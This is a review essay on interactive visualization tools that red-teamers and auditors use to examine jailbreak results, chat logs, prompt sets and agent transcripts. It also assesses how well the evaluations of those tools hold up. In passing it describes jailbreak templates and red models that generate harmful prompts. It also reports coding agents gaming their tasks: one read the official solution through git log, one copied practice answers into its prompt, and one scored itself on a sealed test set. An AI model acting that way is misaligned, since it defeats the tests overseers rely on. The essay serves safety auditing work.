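# Interactive visualization as a tool for AI red-teamers and safety auditors

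## What auditors read and what a visualization is meant to improve

Red-teamers and safety auditors try to find out how an AI system goes wrong, and they have far more to read than they have time for. Interactive visualization software draws a large body of test results as a picture and lets them filter it, rearrange it and open the text behind any part of it. In such software, which researchers call visual analytics, the computer summarizes and draws the results while the person explores and judges them. Whether the picture helps auditors depends on what they read and what counts as help.

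### Red-teamers, auditors and their material

The term red-teaming comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23. Their job titles ranged from penetration tester to "inventory at a weed farm", but they all had an urge to push the models past their limits, by hand and without malice. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) define red-teaming as proactively attacking a model to identify its vulnerabilities. A red-teamer is therefore someone who deliberately tries to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that the failure can be fixed.

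"Auditing" is a broader term than "red-teaming" and is used less precisely. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) uses it for any systematic probing of a system with diverse inputs, and treats red-teaming as one form of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses it for something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders with access to non-public information verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security. In a sense that covers both uses, a safety auditor is a person who examines an AI system's behaviour or internals to judge whether it is safe, whether they work inside or outside the company that built it.

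The simplest thing a red-teamer or auditor reads is a prompt, the text a user sends, together with the model's response. Red-teamers build an attack corpus from prompts they have written to make a model misbehave, usually with the responses attached. Each item is short, but the corpus contains very many of them.

Agents give auditors longer records to read. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and calling software tools. Its transcript, which some papers call a trajectory or trace, contains all its messages, tool calls and results. The misbehavior an auditor is looking for may be one line among hundreds. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which describes a tool for mapping what agents do, uses more than 63,000 separate actions from three sets of coding tests.

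Auditors with access to a model's internals can also look at activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. A large model computes thousands of these unlabeled numbers at every layer for each word or word fragment. Researchers search them for features, which are directions or patterns they can assign a meaning, such as "this text is about deception".

Nobody reads all of this, so teams use automated tools to go through it first. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that human red-teaming is costly and hard to scale. Researchers now also use one AI model to probe another, but people then have the automated auditor's output to review. The usual filter for that output is an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. A judge may miss a failure that nobody has described to it. Zhong and colleagues showed one judge, Claude Opus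 4.6, an action in which a coding agent used `git log`, which lists a project's past versions, to get at the official solution to its task. The judge rated the action as non-suspicious, "a routine investigation step", and recognized the problem only after it was given the report describing the exploit. This is a single case, and the researchers do not claim that judges will stay this weak.

### One prompt, from text to finding

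In an invented example, a red-teamer testing a shopping assistant types, "Which of these foraging guides will teach me to tell safe mushrooms by taste?" Park and colleagues mention real foraging books on Amazon, probably written by an AI, that recommended identifying mushrooms by smell or taste, a method experts consider life-threatening.

Someone first has to think of a scenario to test, such as one about mushrooms. In the system that Park and colleagues built, an AI component proposes scenarios and the auditor decides which to pursue. The assistant's answer then needs a label. Purpura and colleagues describe three automatic ways to produce one, and a person has to choose among them. A keyword list is easy to control but does not account for meaning, so it would miss harm in a friendly book recommendation. A trained classifier struggles with kinds of harm that were not in its training examples.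 An LLM judge is easy to set up, but its verdict depends on its instructions.

Next the software turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that texts with similar meaning get similar numbers. If the team embeds the raw prompt, it will probably land among other questions about mushrooms. A red-teamer would rather see it among other requests that tempt the assistant to endorse dangerous advice, whatever the product. Zhong and colleagues had the same problem with code, where actions tended to group by project rather than by purpose. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, rewrite each action as a short summary of its purpose, and they adjusted the instructions by hand until actions with similar intent came out close together. A second model, Gemini Embedding 001, then converted each summary into 3,072 numbers. This conversion is fully automatic, but by choosing the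 model, the team accepts a notion of similarity that it did not write.

People can't see a space of 3,072 dimensions, so a projection method such as t-SNE or UMAP places the embeddings on a flat map, which distorts some of the distances between them. Zhong and colleagues compared t-SNE with four alternatives and kept it because they judged by eye that its clusters were the easiest to interpret. They also duplicated points from the smaller groups so that the largest group would not dominate the layout.

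Now that the mushroom prompt is a dot, someone must decide what its colour represents, such as the harm label or the version of the assistant. Hodoscope uses colour to compare groups. For each spot on the map, it takes the density of one group's points, subtracts the average density of the other groups, and paints the excess red. The red areas therefore depend on which groups the analyst chose to compare.

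Finally, the auditor notices a red patch, clicks on the dot, reads the exchange and decides whether recommending that book was a failure. If so, the auditor writes a finding that gives the prompt, the response, why it matters and how to reproduce it. In Park and colleagues' system, however, one AI component flags candidate failures and another drafts the report, and the 71 auditors who tried it often accepted the flags and drafts with little change.

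### What interaction adds

An interactive version of this map lets the auditor undo some of those choices, which a printed version would fix in place. Filtering hides whatever is irrelevant for the moment, so the auditor can view, for example, only harmful responses from the newest version of the assistant. Linked views put the map beside a table or a timeline, and selecting items in one highlights the same items in the other. This may show that a tight cluster of dots is one red-teamer's work from one afternoon.

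Clicking through to the source text probably matters most in an audit, because it lets a person check the summary and the label against the original words. In Hodoscope, the summaries affect only where a point sits on the map, and clicking a point opens the raw tool call. In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman described a sequence of overview, zoom, filter and details on demand, and clicking through is the last of these steps. A fuller list from the same paper, which the course notes *Interactivity in Information Visualization* reproduce, also includes a history of the user's actions. An auditor can use that history to see which parts of the map nobody has opened.

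### Four outcomes

A tool can be judged by three outcomes. The first is how many real problems people find with it, counting distinct failures that hold up on inspection. If ten rewordings of the mushroom question all succeed, they count as ten successful attacks but one problem. The second is the number of false alarms, which are items that an auditor reports, or stops to examine, and that prove harmless. The third is time, which experimenters can measure in minutes or, as Zhong and colleagues do, by the number of items a person has to inspect before the first confirmed problem.

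The last is calibration, the match between how much an auditor believes they have found and how much they have actually found. It is hard to measure because someone has to find out what the auditor missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) did this for two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. Paralegals used an IBM system to search a file of just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, by keyword. The lawyers could request further searches as often as they liked, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed that more than 75% of the relevant documents had been found. The researchers then drew random samples from promising parts of the unretrieved file, and the lawyers judged these without knowing where they came from.

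Across 40 searches, an average of 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of all the relevant documents. The 20% is an upper limit, because the samples left out the less promising parts of the file. At those averages, if 100 relevant documents exist, a lawyer retrieves about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant, and believes that at most seven relevant ones are missing, when 80 are. Blair and Maron attribute this misjudgment to users seeing only the retrieved documents, which look good. An auditor looking at a map full of dots could be misled in the same way.

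Satisfaction ratings measure none of the four. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data from 73 studies of computer interfaces. In the 39 that measured both satisfaction and effectiveness, such as accuracy and completed tasks, the average correlation was 0.164, so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation was positive in 86% of the studies. Six studies also asked people how well they thought they had done, and their answers had a correlation of 0.22 with their actual performance, which was not significantly different from zero. Nearly half of the 73 studies used tasks as simple as pointing and clicking, though the correlations did not differ significantly for harder tasks. Auditors' satisfaction with a tool is therefore only weak evidence that the tool is good.

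Trust needs the same caution, because a visualization can make an analyst's inferences seem more accurate without making them more accurate. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) surveys 200 papers on visualization meant to raise people's trust in models. One definition it cites includes both kinds of accuracy, describing trust as "the actual and perceived accuracy of an analyst's inferences".

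### Workload

Cognitive load is how much of a person's limited attention and memory a task uses. Someone comparing 50 transcripts has to remember the earlier ones while reading the later ones, and a display that shows them side by side might reduce how much they have to remember. Researchers usually measure cognitive load with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, used it, and some scholars suspect this is partly out of tradition.

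People rate the task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. In the full procedure they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose, for each pair, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is

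score = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) ÷ 15.

If a person rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, it adds 5 × 80 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the total. If they also rate frustration at 80 but never pick it, it adds nothing. Many studies skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which can give a different score. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) tried the full procedure on seven people after a chart-reading task, and the average was 52 without weights and 65 with them. The sample is very small, but the gap is a reason not to compare scores across studies that used different versions.

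All six scales record what people report. NASA's manual tells participants that there are no effective "rulers" for workload, and that asking people is one way to find out about it. Even on the performance scale, participants rate how successful they think they were, so an auditor who has unknowingly missed four problems out of five can honestly mark "good". Low scores on the other scales are ambiguous too. The display may have done the tedious part of the search, or it may have hidden most of the transcripts and the auditor never went looking for them.

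### The case for pictures and the case for doubt

These tools are meant to help people notice patterns nobody specified in advance. Without them, auditors tend to test what they already suspect. In a formative study for *Vipera* (2025), a tool for auditing image generators, auditors often relied on intuition and personal experience and so failed to explore the "unknown unknowns". A map can show them patterns they didn't suspect. In one of the Hodoscope tests, only 79 of 4,006 actions (2%) involved the `git log` trick, yet they formed a cluster that a reviewer could identify in minutes. The reviewers had built the tool themselves, though they worked blind to the known exploit. Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave 33 students an artificial data set on body mass index and daily steps that forms a picture of a gorilla when plotted. The odds of discovering the gorilla were 4.8 times as high among students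 without a specific hypothesis to test as among those with one, some of whom never made the plot. The experiment was small, and Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, rejected the conclusion that hypotheses are a liability, arguing that this is true only of bad ones.

One objection to visualization is that a picture shows only what someone measured and drew. If no red-teamer thinks of mushrooms, the map has no dot for them, and the blank space looks the same as a region where the assistant is safe. If the summary of a transcript omits the one line that mattered, its dot sits among harmless ones and an auditor has no reason to click it. Hodoscope uses colour to mark differences between groups, so it doesn't highlight a fault that every model in the comparison shares equally, however serious the fault is. Zhong and colleagues openly accept this risk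 on the grounds that misbehaviour tends to appear unequally across models and tests. Even the gorilla is visible only to a student who plots steps against body mass index, and data with 3,072 numbers per item has no such obvious pair of axes to try first.

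## Case studies, expert interviews and ratings of tools for prompts

Developers usually test whether a visual tool helps in practice by showing it to a few experts and recording what the experts do and say. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers on interactive visualization for machine learning. All of them included a case study, though some described hypothetical users instead of real experts. Only eight papers measured how well people performed with the tool. Nineteen described or quantified how a model changed after someone acted on what they had seen.

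In 2024 and 2025, four research teams published tools for people who work with attack prompts. All four teams relied on the same kind of evidence, and none compared experts using the tool with experts doing the same work without it.

### A chart of attack results and the judge behind it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Security teams collect jailbreaks and try them on their own models, and *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes software for examining the results. The software combines each forbidden question in a collection with each template, the reusable text around the question, and sends the combinations to the model. GPT-4 then acts as an LLM judge and classifies each response as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

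The software has five linked views. The user picks questions and templates in the configuration view. The summary view shows a grid with a column for each question, a row for each template and a pie chart in each cell, divided by category. Clicking a question opens the response view, a t-SNE map of the answers in which compliance is red and refusal is blue. A blue dot among red ones may have the wrong label, so the user can read the response and correct the label. The corrections are added to GPT-4's instructions as examples, along with any extra criteria the user writes, and GPT-4 relabels the responses. The keyword view places words from the templates in a square whose corners represent the four categories, and the instance view opens a template for editing and retesting. *NeuroBreak* (2025) similarly uses multiple views to examine the inside of the model.

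A word's position in the keyword view is the average of the four corners, weighted by the share of its results in each category. This reduces four shares to two coordinates, so different mixtures can have the same position. For example, a word appears in the centre of the square whether its results are split evenly between two opposite corners or among all four.

The case study follows one expert, a doctoral student in machine-learning security who had helped design the system. The expert ran each combination three times on GPT-3.5, noticed some blue dots inside red clusters and corrected the labels that looked wrong. Nearly half of the attacks succeeded. The pie charts within a row tended to look alike, which suggested that success depended more on the template than on the question. A single success rate would not have shown this pattern, though a spreadsheet of row and column averages might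 have.

Six outside experts also tried the system, in sessions of about 90 minutes. The developers first demonstrated it with the case study, then let the experts explore and asked for their opinions. All six agreed that it made jailbreaks easier to evaluate. One wanted text labels beside the clusters, and another thought the keyword view would be less useful for a small number of prompts. In one session, the expert's corrections did not make GPT-4's next round of labels more accurate. Feng and colleagues do not report how many weaknesses the experts found or how long they took.

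The measurements in the paper are of GPT-4's agreement with human labels. The researchers and two of the experts who had helped with the design labelled 480 responses to 20 questions by hand, and kept 400 of them as a test. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 321 of the test responses (80.25%) with its default instructions, and on 361 (90.25%) after it was given four labelled examples for each question and extra criteria from the experts.

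How far one error in five distorts the summary chart depends on which categories the judge confuses, and the paper does not give that breakdown. A simplified version with only two categories, success and failure, shows the range. Suppose the judge mislabels 20% of the successful attacks and 20% of the failed ones. If the true success rate is p, the chart shows

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6 × p.

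| True success rate | Chart with 20% errors in both directions | Chart with 10% errors in both directions | Possible range if 20% of labels are wrong, all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 18% | 0–30% |
| 30% | 38% | 34% | 10–50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30–70% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 70–100% |

Labelling errors in both directions pull every rate towards the middle. A safety update that cuts successful attacks from 30% to 10% would appear to cut them only from 38% to 26%. The real distortion may be smaller, because confusing a full refusal with a partial one doesn't change the number of successes, and because the researchers had removed duplicate answers such as stock refusals, which are probably the easiest to label.

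Individual cells are less reliable than totals. With three runs per combination, one wrong label changes a third of the pie. If errors are independent and one label in five is wrong, all three labels are right in 51% of cells (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one label in ten is wrong, all three are right in 73% of cells.

The errors probably aren't independent. GPT-4's accuracy varied from question to question, and it sometimes failed to recognize adult content as prohibited. If it mislabels the same kind of answer every time, the errors run down a whole column of the grid, and the audited model appears to handle that question safely. The response view is little help in that case, because when every label in a cluster is wrong, no dot stands out by its colour.

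### Searching chat logs and steering training

Some jailbreaks never reach a public collection because the people who use them keep them private. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) helps users find them in logs of real conversations, including a public set of one million chats. A filter panel narrows the logs, for instance to conversations that are in English, involve one model and have been flagged by a moderation tool. The cluster view plots the remaining conversations on a UMAP map with 666 jailbreak prompts that researchers had already collected. It outlines each tile in a colour between green and red, according to the tile's attack success rate. The user selects a region and opens one of its conversations in a third view, which marks the harmful turns. The last view shows a suspicious message beside the five known jailbreaks most similar to it.

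An auditor would need to know how the software calculates those colours. It counts an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of the model's responses, so that tool's mistakes affect the success rate. A region with no conversations gets a rate of zero, so it has the same green as a region where every attack failed.

The filter also affects the success rate. In one case study, an expert kept only the 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4 and found a region where 25 of 28 (89%) counted as successful attacks. Because these conversations had already been selected for harmful content, that rate is weak evidence of how often such attempts work. In the other case study, the filter kept only conversations with a harmful response in a later turn, so presumably all 503 remaining conversations counted as successes and had the same colour.

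The expert in the first case study identified a kind of jailbreak unlike those in the reference collection, then searched the internet and found that an earlier paper had documented it. The finding is still useful because the collection was incomplete, but an auditor who relied on the tool alone would have reported the jailbreak as new.

Nine experts tried JailbreakHunter, and all of them found jailbreak prompts. Two of the nine had also advised on its design. Jin and colleagues describe two of the sessions in detail but don't say how many distinct jailbreaks each expert found or how long it took. Finding one may not be hard in logs already filtered for harmful responses.

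On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts gave average ratings of 6.33 for the ease of identifying suspicious conversations on the map, 5.11 for identifying jailbreak prompts with the whole system and 4.89 for understanding what a group of conversations had in common. The map may be better at helping people choose where to look than at explaining what is there, but nine people are too few to be sure. The average score on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, was 68.7. Two experts worried that the number of functions would overwhelm new users. Another asked for a history of inspected conversations to avoid opening the same one twice.

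Unlike the other teams, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured in *AdversaFlow* whether a model became safer after an expert used the display. Their system follows a model through repeated rounds of safety training. In each round, a "red model" writes harmful prompts, the target model answers them and a third model scores the answers. The scored answers then become training data for both the red model and the target.

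The central view draws the answers as coloured bands, one for each level of harm from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), which widen or narrow from round to round. Zooming in shows which types of risk feed each band. Other views map the prompts, plot safety against general ability and list the prompts whose answers change most. To rank that list, the software adds up the changes in level:

fluctuation = sum of |level in this round − level in the previous round|.

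A prompt whose answers go from level 0 to level 5 and back scores 10, but one that gets a level-5 answer in every round scores 0 and appears at the bottom of the list, even though it is the clearest failure. The user has to find it through the bands instead.

Two security experts from outside the design team used the system over four meetings, because each round of training took about an hour. After 20 rounds, one of them saw that training had concentrated on malicious uses, and shifted it towards prompts that seek private information. The expert later chose the model from round 25 as the best candidate. Deng and colleagues tested that model on 384 prompts from a separate data set. Attacks succeeded on 87.2% of the prompts against the original model, 48.4% after 25 rounds of automatic training and 44.3% after 25 rounds that included the expert's changes.

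The last two figures differ by about 16 prompts. About 13 of those were in a category of discriminatory and offensive content, which the expert had not singled out. The test contained only three prompts that sought private information, and two of them succeeded against each version. The average toxicity score was almost the same with the expert's changes (0.146) as without them (0.145). Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain the gap. Even if the gap is real, the comparison is between an expert with a display and no expert. Someone reading the same results in a table might have made the same adjustment.

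### Filling the gaps in a set of test prompts

Red-teamers also need to find the prompts that nobody has written yet. For *Exploring Empty Spaces*, Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 machine-learning practitioners at Apple about how they extend their data sets, and one of them asked, "How do you know what's missing?" The team then built Amplio, which turns each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers and uses UMAP to flatten the embeddings into a map. It presents the sparse and blank parts of the map as "empty spaces" where new test prompts might be worth adding, though its developers acknowledge that flattening can create blanks that aren't real gaps. Users can filter prompts by category and length and search them in a table. Clicking on a prompt's dot on the map opens a panel with three ways to make new prompts from it.

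The method called Augment with Concepts adds ideas to a prompt or takes them away. To build it, the developers trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks an embedding down into a few recurring directions. For safety work they used 2.8 million prompts and snippets of conversation, from which the network learned 10,000 directions. A language model then gave each direction a label. The user chooses concepts from a list and sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each, and the software computes

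new embedding = old embedding + sum of (weight × concept direction).

A program called Vec2Text converts the result back into a sentence, and a language model repairs the grammar. For example, a red-teamer could add the concept "children" at full weight to the mushroom question, hoping to get a question about foraging with children.

Augment by Interpolation blends two prompts. The user draws an arrow on the map from one to the other, and the software picks equally spaced points on the straight line between their embeddings:

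new embedding = start + α × (end − start).

Three new prompts use α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and Vec2Text and the language model again produce the text. The line runs through 768 dimensions, so the new prompts often land away from the arrow when UMAP places them on the two-dimensional map. This confused some users.

Augment with LLM is much simpler. The user writes an instruction or picks a suggested one, and GPT-4o mini produces variations of the selected prompt without using the embeddings.

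None of these methods lets a user point to a blank area and ask for a prompt that belongs there. Even the arrow snaps to the nearest existing prompt. A red-teamer who sees a gap has to choose a nearby prompt, generate variations and see where the new dots land.

Eighteen experienced red-teamers, all Apple employees, tried Amplio in video calls of about an hour. Their task was to make a sample of 1,000 prompts from a public Anthropic data set more diverse, so that it would help red-teamers find more harmful behaviour. They explored the data for about five minutes and then spent about eight minutes on each method, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody did the task without Amplio, so the study can compare the methods only with one another.

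Working for about 24 minutes each, the participants generated 1,218 prompts, an average of 68 per person, and deleted about three each. The total depends heavily on a slider that sets how many prompts one click produces, up to ten, so Yeh and colleagues call the number of prompts per method somewhat arbitrary. The participants clicked the button about 12 times each and started from an average of seven prompts. A typical participant therefore produced roughly ten variations on each of seven starting points, which makes the total a poor measure of how many distinct problems the prompts could reveal.

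Participants rated the tool's ease of use at 4.67 out of 5 and their willingness to use it again at 4.78. Fourteen of the 18 ranked plain language-model prompting as the most useful method, and ten ranked concepts last. Four said that their familiarity with language models may have influenced their choice. Participants had complaints about all three methods. The language model's sentences were repetitive, and six people found that it refused some requests. Seven said that interpolation did not capture what they wanted, and sometimes it just put the two original questions side by side. Concepts could add unrelated material, such as an unexplained reference to knees.

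The favourite method is also the only one a red-teamer could use in an ordinary chat window. If the map adds anything to it, it probably does so by helping users choose a starting point. Seven participants began with clusters that had few points, and four looked for dots far from the others. But four chose the most controversial or interesting categories and three chose very short or very long prompts, all of which they could have found just as easily in a sorted table.

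Yeh and colleagues claim that the new prompts are diverse, based on participants' ratings and on the finished map, where different people's dots generally fill different areas. They report no computed measure of diversity. People who start from different prompts would probably end up in different areas with any tool.

The study also does not show that the new prompts expose more model failures. Amplio does not send prompts to the model under test, and the researchers report no later test of the 1,218 prompts. One participant asked for a way to try the prompts on a target model, which Yeh and colleagues list as future work. A prompt can reach a new part of the map because it no longer tests the model. In one of their examples, a blend of two questions asks about responsible pet care, which a model can discuss without harm.

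### What experts' opinions can settle

Subramonyam and Hullman call a successful case study an existence proof because it shows that a tool can help someone at least once. To show that it helps on average, researchers need more cases and a baseline of what the experts would do without it. For example, in *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024) gave 12 safety-policy experts at Apple a map of prompts and responses on which they could define regions such as "violence" and attach rules to them. The software matched examples to the experts' categories with 85.8% accuracy. The experts wrote new rules for real faults, including summaries that assumed the wrong gender, but it is unknown how many of those faults they would have noticed in a plain list.

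A case study is also a selected example. Subramonyam and Hullman found that authors rarely say how many attempts they made before finding one that worked, and that some consult the same few experts to design a tool and to evaluate it. The evaluations of JailbreakLens and JailbreakHunter both included people who had helped with the design.

The developers had practical reasons for evaluating their tools this way. Jin and colleagues point out that few people specialize in jailbreaks, and participants must also be willing to read offensive text. Feng and colleagues had no recognized benchmark for judging jailbreak results, so they made their own. Deng and colleagues did not compare against other red models because most of the best ones were not public. The tasks are also open-ended, and nobody has a complete list of GPT-3.5's weaknesses to check an expert's findings against. Subramonyam and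 Hullman consider small expert studies reasonable in a young field, as long as researchers don't draw general conclusions from them.

Such studies are good at showing whether a tool fits the work. One Amplio participant said that red-teamers mostly open raw data files and "hack together whatever we can". Another wanted the software to use their team's harm categories instead of machine-made labels, and a third wanted to see what colleagues had already added to the same data. A timed experiment would probably have missed these requests, because it usually fixes the task and the tool's functions in advance.

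Complaints in these interviews deserve more weight than praise. The Amplio participants worked for the company that built the tool, and the expert in the JailbreakLens case study had helped design the system, so they had some reason to be kind but no obvious reason to invent problems.

High ratings do not show that auditors find more. Hornbæk and Law found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness, so a rating of 4.67 out of 5 is little evidence of better red-teaming. The four tool studies did not measure calibration either. JailbreakHunter's usability questionnaire comes closest, with an item about feeling confident while using the system, but the item does not cover how much the experts think they have found.

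The shortage of experts explains the small samples better than it explains the missing baseline. Yeh and colleagues already had 18 red-teamers trying three methods in varied order. They could have added another eight-minute session with the same language model and a plain list of prompts, but no map, to get some indication of whether the map changes what people write. Running the prompts written with and without the map on the same model, and counting the distinct failures from each set, would have tested whether the change matters.

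## Experiments that compare one interface with another

Several research teams have run the kind of comparison that was missing for the prompt tools. People do similar work with a new display and with a plainer one, and the researchers time them, score their answers or count what they produce. One experiment is about auditing image generators, and the rest are about reading transcripts of AI agents. Few participants audit AI systems for a living.

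### One auditing tool in four versions

*Vipera* describes a tool in which the auditor types a prompt, receives a batch of images and chooses criteria for judging them, such as a doctor's gender. GPT-5-mini labels every image on each criterion, and a bar chart shows the counts. The tool also offers two kinds of guidance, a scene graph and AI suggestions. The scene graph is a tree of the things in the images, split into foreground and background, to which the auditor attaches criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafts the first tree from four randomly chosen images. The AI suggestions are either new criteria, each based on a difference between two images, or new prompts, for instance with "nurse" in place of "doctor".

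To separate the effects of the scene graph and the suggestions, the developers built a baseline with neither, a version with only the scene graph, one with only the suggestions, and a full version with both. All four kept the automatic labels and bar charts, so every participant had charts while auditing.

Twenty of the 24 participants were students and four were expert auditors. Each person used three versions for 15 minutes apiece, trying to gather as many insights as possible about the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Everyone began with the baseline and finished with the full version. In between, 12 people used the scene graph alone and the other 12 used the suggestions alone.

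Participants filled in the NASA-TLX scales for all three versions at the end, so they rated the baseline at least half an hour after using it. They rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the baseline. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equivalent, was 0.0066, or 0.0397 after a correction for the number of tests. These values match a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences in the direction the researchers hoped for. A two-sided test, the more cautious convention, would double the corrected value to about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Self-rated performance is also weak evidence of actual performance, as Hornbæk and Law's correlations showed.

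The evidence on mental demand is stronger. Mental demand fell sharply when people moved from the baseline to the suggestions alone, and the difference remains significant in a two-sided test with correction (p of about 0.004). With the scene graph alone, the median rating was slightly higher than with the baseline. Some participants said the graph made them examine images more systematically, while others found it overwhelming or felt pressured by it.

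Because the order was fixed, the ratings of the full version mix the effect of the tool with the effects of using it last. Participants always used it third, after half an hour of auditing the same model on the same topic. By then they had practice, which makes the work easier, but they had also already made the obvious findings and may have been tired. The developers chose this order because they expected people who started with the full version to judge the baseline by what it lacked. One expert auditor gave some support to a fixed order, saying that with the AI guidance first, they would probably have relied on it and missed what they learned from looking at the images.

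Comparing the group that used the scene graph alone with the group that used the suggestions alone avoids most of the problem. Both groups used the same baseline first, so practice should have helped them about equally. Mental demand fell clearly only in the suggestions group, so the suggestions are a better explanation for the drop than practice, although the developers do not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups.

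### What the bookmarks counted

According to the activity logs, people used more criteria with each guided version than with the baseline, and the most with the full version. The numbers of prompts and images rose mainly when suggestions were available. The language model wrote 87.2% of the criteria and 61.8% of the prompts in the suggestions-only version, and 78.4% and 50.8% in the full version, so these counts partly measure how often people accepted its suggestions rather than how broadly they explored.

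The developers also wanted to know how many insights people had. They counted bookmarks, the images and charts that a participant saved for the report, because it is hard to say where one insight ends and the next begins. Participants averaged 1.2 bookmarks per prompt with the baseline, 1.2 with the scene graph, 0.9 with the suggestions and 0.8 with the full version.

The number of bookmarks is a poor measure of insight. Someone may save three charts that support one observation, or write down an observation and save nothing. All bookmarks count equally, whether they record a hand with six fingers or a pattern of racial bias, and whether the labels behind them are right or wrong. Dividing by the number of prompts can also give a higher score to someone who saved less. A person who makes 6 bookmarks from 5 prompts scores 1.2, while a person who makes 8 bookmarks from 10 prompts scores 0.8.

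The total number of bookmarks also fell in this experiment. The developers think the suggestions led people to explore more and document less. Running out of easy findings would also lower the figure for the full version, but it doesn't explain why the suggestions scored lower than the scene graph when both came second. People may have looked less closely at prompts they hadn't thought of themselves.

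Participants wrote a report with each version. A better measure would have been the number of distinct, correct findings in each report, counted by judges who did not know which version it came from. The developers instead grouped the findings by theme, so it is unknown whether anyone found more real problems with the full version.

Errors in the automatic labels make that gap more important. Many participants noticed wrong labels, but only about half of them tried to correct the labels or asked for new ones, and many trusted the wrong results. The bar chart still counts the uncorrected labels and doesn't distinguish them from correct ones.

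### Looking things up in a transcript

Questions with known answers are easier to score than free exploration. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could answer such questions about an agent's run. Their display splits the transcript into visually distinct cards for reasoning, tool calls and results, and adds a timeline, file previews and a view of the terminal. They compared it with the Hermes Dashboard, the viewer that comes with the agent they used.

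Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 or 15 questions about each of four transcripts, two from an agent training an image classifier and two from an agent improving a prompt for medical questions. Eight people each read one transcript per interface, always from different tasks so that memory of the first couldn't help with the second. Half started with AgentGUI.

Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, and they reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. One person scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard average would be about 84%, and the gap in accuracy would shrink from 13 points to about nine.

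Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, and the quiz told people where to find it. The experiment therefore measured how fast people retrieve a fact when they know what they want and where it is. On questions about how the agent spent its time, for example, people were 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI, which has a chart of this, than with the dashboard, where they had to work it out from message timestamps.

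Zhao and colleagues gave readers set questions about the transcripts, but an auditor usually starts with less guidance. Two of the transcripts contained misconduct that would interest an auditor. In the first, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into its final prompt, against instructions, and scored 1.00 on the practice set but 0.42 on the test. In the second, the agent scored itself twice on a test set that was supposed to stay sealed. Zhao and colleagues could have used these transcripts to test whether readers notice misconduct unprompted, but they scored only answers to the set questions.

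### What eight people can establish

Zhao and colleagues used a permutation test, which is simple enough to work by hand. For each person, they subtracted the average time per question with the dashboard from the average time with AgentGUI. If the choice of interface made no difference, each person's result could just as easily have come out with the opposite sign. Eight people give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs, and

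p = (number of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average) ÷ 256.

Suppose the eight differences were −100, −95, −80, −70, −55, −45, −5 and +10 seconds, invented numbers with the published average of −55. Only two other patterns of signs give an average at least as far below zero: everybody is faster with AgentGUI, or only the person with the 5-second difference is slower. Reversing the signs in these three patterns gives three averages equally far above zero, so six of the 256 patterns count, and p = 6/256 = 0.023, the value Zhao and colleagues report for time. The real differences must have been distributed similarly, because 6/256 arises only if seven people were faster and one was slower, and the slower person lost less time than six of the others saved. For accuracy, p was 8/256, or 0.031.

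With eight people, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/256, because the observed pattern of differences and its mirror image always count. It reaches that minimum when everyone's difference has the same sign, as happened for the questions about the agent's use of time. The minimum is higher for smaller groups.

| People | Sign patterns | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
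| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |

Zhao and colleagues compared time and accuracy on five types of question, which makes ten tests. A standard correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005, but the lowest p-value possible with eight participants is higher than that. The overall gain in speed is reasonably well supported, but the claims about particular types of question are not.

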